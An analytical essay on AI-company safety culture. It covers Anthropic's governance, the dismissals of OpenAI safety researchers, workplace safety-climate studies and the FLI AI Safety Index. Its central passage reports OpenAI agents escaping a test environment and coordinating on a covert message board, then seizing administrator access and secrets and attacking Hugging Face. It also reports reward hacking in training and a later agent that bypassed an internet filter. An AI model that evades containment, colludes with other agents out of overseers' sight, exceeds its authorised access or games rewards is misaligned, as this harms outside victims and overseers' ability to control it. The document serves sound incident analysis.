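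According to the same account, automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so models continued to train on them. This resembles the problem Vaughan described. Reviewers who see many alerts will often be right to dismiss one, which can lead them to dismiss serious ones too. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

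### The call to slow down

In July 2026 Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the statement argued that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for companies to slow down alone. In an essay published on September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate with one another on the pace of development, and support global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for others.

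Evaluators embedded at Anthropic might see an unreviewed test or an overloaded team months before an outsider received a report. NASA's outside safety panel, for example, visited too rarely to learn much. But embedded evaluators would still need a way to report their findings without Anthropic's permission, and someone with power over a launch would have to listen.

The other two steps depend on competitors and governments. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming that the company will not slow down on its own. He also says its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic's leaders can consistently believe that everyone should slow down and that slowing down alone would be useless. But every company can use this argument, whether or not its leaders want to slow down.

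Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic four days before the essay appeared. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted by Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives".

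Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, says Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had concluded that no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His position was close to Amodei's, except that Coxon thought the lack of coordination was a reason to stop taking part.

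Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was doing its best but was not on track to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. A senior employee was able to say this in public weeks before a share sale, which is good evidence that people at Anthropic can express serious disagreement, although speaking freely does not by itself change what a company builds.

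### Decisions and recruitment

The best evidence that Anthropic's mission affects its decisions is its refusal to remove restrictions on how the US military could use Claude, after which the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). A court ruled in August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). Google and other competitors faced similar pressure and accepted the Pentagon's terms. The refusal may have won Anthropic goodwill among customers and researchers, but its leaders could not have known that the benefits would outweigh the loss of government business.

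Anthropic's handling of Mythos is harder to interpret. The company initially gave the model to selected partners rather than releasing it widely, and they used it to find and fix security flaws. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argued that this also served the company's image. The AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* notes her points that Anthropic did not compare Mythos with existing security tools or publish the model's false alarm rate, and that limited access made the company's claims harder for independent experts to check. Restricting a powerful hacking tool can be both a sensible precaution and good publicity. Anthropic could have answered much of her objection by giving independent evaluators access, without releasing the model publicly.

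The mission helps with recruitment. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and Anthropic then employed him to make its models more capable. The company tells investors that one of its main advantages is "a low-ego, truth-seeking environment" in which safety and capability reinforce each other. The mission may make AI safer if it attracts talented people who would otherwise work for a less careful company, but it may make AI less safe if it persuades people who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry to build powerful models.

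Employees who joined for the mission also have money at stake. According to The Tech Portal, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their incentive to prioritize the share price, but each still held about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price. The trustees are the only people in the structure whom Anthropic deliberately kept free of a financial interest in the company.

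## OpenAI: the warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic was slow to notice similar break-ins by its own models, but some OpenAI staff had noticed by late May that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI kept training and testing its models, and the people in charge of security did not understand the problem until after the attack.

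### What staff knew, and when

On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) add details from the longer report. The "message board" in the table is OpenAI's name for a channel that agents improvised to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work separately.

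| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
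| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by agents had caused an outage on an internal server | The security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server |
| July 7–8 | The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and agents soon set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face | The evaluations continued |
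| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the evaluation runs |
| July 20–21 | Staff connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and then the public |

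The team that saw the problem in May had the earliest information. In its shorter account, OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom the team told or whether the team could have stopped a training run. The models OpenAI had begun training in those weeks were research prototypes it did not plan to release, so stopping their training would not have directly delayed a product.

On June 27 the on-call staff had the information and evidently the authority to stop the evaluation, since they considered doing so. Axios does not report why they let it continue, and OpenAI left this alert out of its shorter account. They may have judged the activity harmless, which would be a technical mistake, or they may have thought that interrupting a test would be unwelcome, which would suggest a problem with the culture.

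By early July, at least two groups had come across the message board, the team in May and the responders in June. The leaders who handled the outage had the authority to act, but OpenAI says the board's existence was "not apparent" to them. They treated the outage as a security fault and fixed it, and testing resumed.

Staff acted quickly on July 19, once people with the authority to act finally had the information they needed. But by then OpenAI had a pressing reason of its own to act, because the agents had gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. The company also learned about its role in the outside attack partly from the victim. Drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that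 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that they had already been revoked, and realised who was responsible.

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" and did not mention the warnings from May and June. However, it called its findings preliminary and gave a much fuller account five weeks later. Microsoft took longer to correct its post about the stolen signing key.

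### Whether the warnings were clear at the time

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter account it wrote that they "should" have. "Should" is easier to defend, because it didn't take hindsight to see that agents were using the internet without permission.

People in the field also knew that agents sometimes behaved this way. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. OpenAI was one of four companies that supplied information for the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

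Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had paused a different pre-release model because it escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, according to the company's July 20 account in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI therefore did not regard such behaviour as a normal part of testing.

The scale of the attack was harder to foresee. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board in July and estimated that 700 of them joined the attack. Someone who saw a single agent leave a note in May could hardly have predicted that, but they could have reported the note and asked whether other agents were doing the same.

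OpenAI might also have answered the question with its automated monitors. It used them to read agents' chains of thought on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because staff had improved the monitors using what they learned from the incident. But even a less sensitive monitor would have given OpenAI some chance of an early warning.

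OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards. There is a good reason to remove the filters that block dangerous requests, because testers cannot find out how well a model attacks if it refuses to try. But that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, so OpenAI could have run the same test, with the same models, under closer supervision. This is the best evidence that a different organisation with the same technology could have avoided the attack or cut it short.

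### Training, pressure and divided responsibility

OpenAI's investigation also found that, during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes received rewards for it. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and got a high score. OpenAI says this training may have made the model behind most of the attack more likely to use similar methods later.

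This cause is partly organisational, because OpenAI's staff choose the training tasks and the scoring rules. Anthropic froze its training environments that April to catch such flaws. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the loopholes it has seen. It measured the growth in this probing only afterwards, when it reviewed the training run for its investigation.

Staff also gave the agents problems that may have had no solution. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Forlini reports that the test's creators suspected that a few tasks were impossible. OpenAI nevertheless let some agents work on them with far more computing effort than its customers can buy. Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the agents' instructions, so outsiders can't tell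 whether clearer limits would have helped.

These choices help explain why the agents behaved as they did, but not why staff carried on after seeing it. One possible reason is pressure to move fast. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, wrote after resigning that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. But a launch deadline is a poor explanation for this failure, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

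Pressure for faster research is a more plausible explanation. On July 21, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", so its leaders saw a trade-off between control and speed. But OpenAI said this after the attack, and it doesn't show that anyone had rejected the same controls earlier to save time.

The failure to pass on information is better documented. OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, and the dates it gives support this. Conway's argument about missing communication paths applies well, because the people who studied the models' behaviour and the people who protected the servers each knew part of the explanation. A security engineer can mistake agents overloading a server for an ordinary technical fault, while a researcher who knew that agents had been exchanging messages since May would have had more reason to ask what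 they were doing on the server.

### Normalisation of deviance

Vaughan's idea of normalisation of deviance explains part of what happened. Agents broke a rule, staff saw them do it, no disaster followed and the work continued. The July repair also resembles NASA's treatment of the damaged O-rings, since staff dealt with the visible damage and went ahead with the next run. In *What Happened*, thezvi criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the server and patching one weakness while it continued to train the models that had learned to use the message board. The repair did not change the models' behaviour, and according to OpenAI's dates, agents had a new message board running on July 8, the same day OpenAI recorded the rebuilt server as ready.

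The comparison is weak in other ways. NASA formally accepted O-ring damage repeatedly over nine years. At OpenAI, only about six weeks passed between the first observation and the new message board, and different people saw different warnings. The leaders in July seem to have believed they had solved the problem. The June 27 decision is the clearest case of staff examining a known breach and letting the test continue, but a single decision doesn't show a gradual drift.

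Vaughan's other idea, structural secrecy, fits better. The people in charge of oversight at NASA at least knew that the O-ring problem existed, whereas OpenAI's leaders in July apparently did not know about the message board.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the attack and began briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. It also moved staff to security and safety work. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Axios reported at the time that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. The company accepted these delays while in a close race with its competitors.

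The changes to incident response address the failures of May to July more directly. OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The need to clarify the last point suggests that some staff hadn't known who had that authority. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also includes a plan to centralise incident response.

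Under one of the new rules, OpenAI expects staff who receive an alert rated among the most severe to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is close to the advance agreement that Kroll and colleagues recommend. On June 27, the evaluation continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default, but only if the system rates the alert as severe. OpenAI has not said publicly how the system would have rated the June alert.

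OpenAI also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is changing its training to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

At about the same time, in August, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed risks, and distributed the work among other teams, according to a report cited in Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. OpenAI said it had not eliminated any of the work. The change could put risk specialists closer to the engineers, but it also means that warnings have to pass between more teams, and OpenAI had just found that warnings got lost that way.

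### The escape in September

Soon after the new measures, on September 20, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

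Containment was therefore still imperfect two months after the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported that researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent more such incidents. But OpenAI responded much more strongly than in June. It stopped nearly everything over a single query to a chatbot, a far smaller matter than agents moving through the company's network. Its new rules may have made the difference, or the new scrutiny from state officials, senators and journalists may have.

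The summer's problems were also more widespread than the public had first heard. On July 28, OpenAI described a few cases, apart from the main attack on Hugging Face, in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. By early October, it had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Those institutions had not necessarily been broken into, but judging by the number, OpenAI seems to have still been discovering what its agents had done.

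OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best evidence that the summer's events affected a launch decision. OpenAI reportedly gave up the release because of how the model behaved, whereas Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro for commercial reasons. The test results are not public, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have accepted the same results a year earlier.

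### Robinson's case against iterative deployment

Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. On October 3, 2026, *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (title as given in NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*).

He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He argued that the failures get bigger as models become more capable. A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot within days, as OpenAI did in 2025, but it may not be able to undo the damage if agents lock up hospitals' computers like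 a ransomware gang.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He thinks new rules and laws won't be enough, because Silicon Valley has little experience of handling dangerous technology. He also believes models' abilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to control them.

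An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The events of August and September support the second claim but give less support to the first, because the pauses came after agents had already attacked another company. Robinson had criticised this method of fixing problems after they have done harm. Zico Kolter's testimony about delays requested by the safety committee is some evidence that OpenAI also slows down before a failure.

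The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, before any release, so delaying launches would not have prevented it. In that respect it fits Robinson's argument poorly. But the habit he describes can also exist inside a laboratory. In July staff found a weakness, patched it and resumed testing without first finding out why agents kept getting through.

OpenAI could answer that the aviation industry also learned much of its caution from accidents, and that gradual release exposes faults that no laboratory test would find. Bing Chat's worst behaviour, for example, became widely known only when many people held long conversations with it. This defence is strongest for limited, reversible faults and much weaker for agents that can break into other companies' systems, because those companies never agreed to take part in the testing.

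### The dismissal of three researchers

The week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him they no longer trusted him, and a security guard then walked him out. He said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He had been warning colleagues for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes these warnings were the real reason.

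Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the researchers' letter, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

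On October 8 the three published that letter to OpenAI's directors and its safety bodies. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. Wang summed up the message to staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the researchers that the whole industry needs to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring,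 and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

The note omits what information the researchers mishandled, who received it and which policy they broke. The public also doesn't know whether other employees had done the same and kept their jobs. Without those facts, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

OpenAI had secrets to protect in its dealings with METR. It allowed the investigators to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. An employee who shared material without permission could have committed a real breach. But Korbak's job required him to discuss sensitive matters with METR, so it is especially important to know what OpenAI allowed him to share. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

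The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The company says it forgives mistakes made in good faith, but employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which mistakes it will forgive. If Edmondson's account of psychological safety is right, they will probably protect themselves by telling outsiders less. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion. OpenAI's 2024 review of Altman's dismissal is a poor model because it reportedly produced no written report.

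### The limits on outside investigators

METR had investigated at OpenAI's invitation, together with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises, instead of the two days first planned. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI limited them to a set of questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

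That scope excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. They confirmed much about the agents, but nothing about who at OpenAI knew of the warnings or why the evaluation continued in June. What the public knows about those decisions comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its judgements during drafting. Any investigator who depends on an invitation will face the same pressure.

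METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI's arrangement provided much less access than METR thinks a thorough investigation needs.

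| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 or later |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with staff about the questions in scope |
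| To search the training data for similar incidents | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
| To judge whether the remedies address the causes | The remedies were out of scope |

The investigators also had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Readers on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation*, quoted a footnote describing how one of the agents failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no evidence of deliberate concealment, but such mistakes are a concern when a model is used to investigate its own behaviour.

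One of those readers argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and asked for the kind of access the NTSB has. Others gave OpenAI some credit for inviting the team back twice when the team needed more data. OpenAI allowed much more scrutiny than it had to. But a company that can choose the dates, the questions and the redactions can keep its managers' decisions out of the report, even if everything in the report is true.

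METR mainly asks about the models, such as what drove the agents and which parts of their training encouraged that behavior. The NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash covered both the software and the managers' decisions. Investigating OpenAI the same way would also mean interviewing the staff who were on call on June 27 and reading the messages they sent that day.

On September 30 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident and how to anticipate others. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. The main model in this attack was never on the market, so the requirement didn't apply to it. In the United States, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve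 its documents. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August, and a state with a subpoena, unlike METR, doesn't need OpenAI's permission to ask why the evaluation continued.

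## Studies and ratings that compare organisations

Cases that came to light through a failure, like those of OpenAI and Uber, can't show how often companies with similar habits avoid harm. To learn that, researchers must compare many organisations on the same measures, much as Nagappan and colleagues compared parts of Windows Vista within a single firm. Psychologists have compared workplaces this way for decades, using injuries as the outcome. Comparisons of AI companies are newer and depend mostly on what the companies publish.

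### Safety climate and accidents

Psychologists usually study safety culture by asking employees how they perceive the safety policies, procedures and practices where they work. They call these perceptions safety climate, and the average across a team or site is its group climate.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of many studies of workers, including nurses, miners, firefighters and offshore oil crews. Workers' safety knowledge and motivation best predicted whether they behaved safely. But group climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries, ahead of personal traits such as conscientiousness. This is a reason to be cautious when a company blames a failure on one person, as xAI did when it said that an employee had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation.

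Christian and colleagues think a good safety climate reduces accidents indirectly. In their account, staff in a workplace that takes safety seriously learn more about hazards and care more about avoiding them, so they behave more safely and have fewer accidents. A statistical test supported this explanation. However, most of the studies measured climate and accidents at about the same time, often by asking the same workers about both, so they can't show whether the climate or the accident record came first.

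Researchers disagree about how well established the link is between safety climate and safety outcomes. *How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019) calls safety climate a robust predictor of these outcomes, citing several meta-analyses. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) concludes that the path from climate to behaviour to accidents is "not as clear cut as commonly assumed".

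### The influence of past injuries

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries after a safety climate survey from studies that counted injuries before it. Researchers had usually treated both kinds as evidence that climate affects injuries. Beus and colleagues argued that studies of earlier injuries test whether injuries affect climate, because people who have seen a colleague hurt may think less of their employer's safety practices.

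| Measured first | Measured later | Correlation | Likely range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group climate | Injuries | −0.24 | −0.65 to 0.18 |
| Injuries | Group climate | −0.29 | −0.66 to 0.08 |
| Injuries | Individual workers' views | −0.16 | −0.39 to 0.07 |
| Group's view of managers' commitment to safety | Injuries | −0.30 | −0.41 to −0.18 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries. A value of −0.24 is modest. If climate and injuries both follow a bell curve, about 58 of 100 workplaces with a worse climate than the median would have more injuries than the median, compared with 42 of 100 with a better climate. The wide ranges mean that the link may be much stronger in some settings and may not exist in others.

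Past injuries predicted the survey answers slightly better than the answers predicted future injuries. The gap is too small to tell us much, since each figure for group climate comes from only 10 or 11 sets of results. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which Beus and colleagues discuss, found the opposite, with figures of −0.33 for injuries after the survey and −0.22 for those before it. Clarke had mixed group and individual results, which may explain the disagreement. Together, the figures suggest that climate and injuries influence each other.

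A staff survey taken soon after an accident partly measures reactions to the accident. If OpenAI had surveyed its staff in October 2026, the answers would have reflected the Hugging Face attack and the dismissal of three researchers, and would have been a poor guide to the culture before the attack.

Employees' views of their managers are more informative. How committed staff thought managers were to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, but only −0.22 with earlier ones. Beus and colleagues found that it was the only part of safety climate that reliably predicted injuries across settings. This gives some support to Lipner and Howard's belief that Microsoft's security push depended on visible backing from top management.

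Some of the questionnaires were seriously flawed because they asked how dangerous the job was. Workers on an oil rig may call it dangerous however well their employer behaves, so such questions inflated the link between past injuries and climate. Missing records, however, may have hidden part of the true effect. A US government audit suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline. Edmondson's hospital research also suggests that workplaces where employees are most afraid may look safer than they are.

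The predictions also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, perhaps because the workplaces had changed. AI companies reorganise often, so a survey of their staff could go out of date quickly.

These studies make it plausible that culture also affects the safety of AI models, but they can't show by how much. Unlike the AI risks that worry Manheim, workplace injuries are common enough to count and happen to the people answering the questions.

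### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the index's summer edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered.

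Seven outside experts then graded the companies in up to six areas each. The areas were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for AI that could escape human control), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered within an area. The institute turned their letter grades into numbers, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0, and averaged them to get a score for each area. Then

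overall score = (sum of the six area scores) / 6

Each area therefore counts equally, so a company's openness affects the result as much as how well it tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Previous edition | Governance | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C− | C |
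| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a safety framework with more detail on how it identifies risks. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team and criticised it for Grok's sexualised images. OpenAI dropped to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety.

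Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. Some of the indicators reflect those views. For example, companies get credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though a company could reasonably reject that call and still test its models well. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey.

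Mistral, the only European company in the index, told Axios that the method penalises developers who let customers download and adapt their models. It argued that these customers can build the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to an indicator that measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards. But offering downloadable models doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since Meta released Llama 4 for anyone to download and still published one.

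The index scores culture mainly on whether employees seem able to report safety concerns without punishment. Reviewers judged this from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside evidence. Although Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute acknowledges that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

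The events of July 2026 exposed a larger weakness in the ratings, since reviewers could hardly grade incidents that companies had not disclosed or noticed. Only weeks before the Hugging Face attack, reviewers had put OpenAI first for risk assessment, crediting its broad tests and its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI staff had seen the first warning signs before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the public didn't know. Anthropic, which came first overall, had not yet discovered its own models' break-ins. The reviewers did warn that companies paid too little attention to the risks of using models internally. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

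### Weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to specified dangers. Anthropic's revised policy was the best-known case. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework, and reviewers said Meta had retreated too.

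One reviewer thought that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It is hard to blame Anthropic alone, because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had noted two months earlier, in December 2025, that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. Such conditions can reinforce each other, because no company has to stop first if each will stop only when its rivals do.

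The four companies have very different governance, from OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to Zuckerberg's personal control of Meta. All four moved in the same direction, so the pressure they share is a more likely explanation than anything specific to one board. Governance may still have affected how far each company went and how openly it explained the change.

### Governance and current harms

The grades also allow a rough test of whether better governance goes with less harmful AI. The index's governance area covers a company's structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Its area for current harms is meant to cover outcomes, including safety test results and serious incidents. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings of the same companies agree. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and n is the number of companies, then

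ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Companies with the same grade each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Company | Rank for governance | Rank for current harms | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
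| Meta | 4 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Z.ai | 7.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| xAI | 7.5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Mistral | 7.5 | 8.5 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 19, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 19)/(9 × 80) = 0.84, or 0.83 after adjusting for tied grades. Most of this apparently strong relationship comes from the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Among the other six, the adjusted figure is only 0.35, and chance alone often produces a value that large with so few companies.

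Even the higher figure would not show that governance makes models safer. The experts could see the evidence for every area, so a good impression of a company in one area may have raised its grade in another. A scandal can also lower both grades, for example if a company harms users and then punishes an employee who complains. Money can raise both, since a rich company can pay lawyers to write a whistleblowing policy and engineers to improve its safety scores.

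Z.ai, a Chinese company, has the largest gap between its grades for governance (F) and current harms (C−). Chinese law may explain this, because it requires security assessments before a company releases a chatbot to the public. Regulation may have made Z.ai's models safer even though the company publishes little about its governance.

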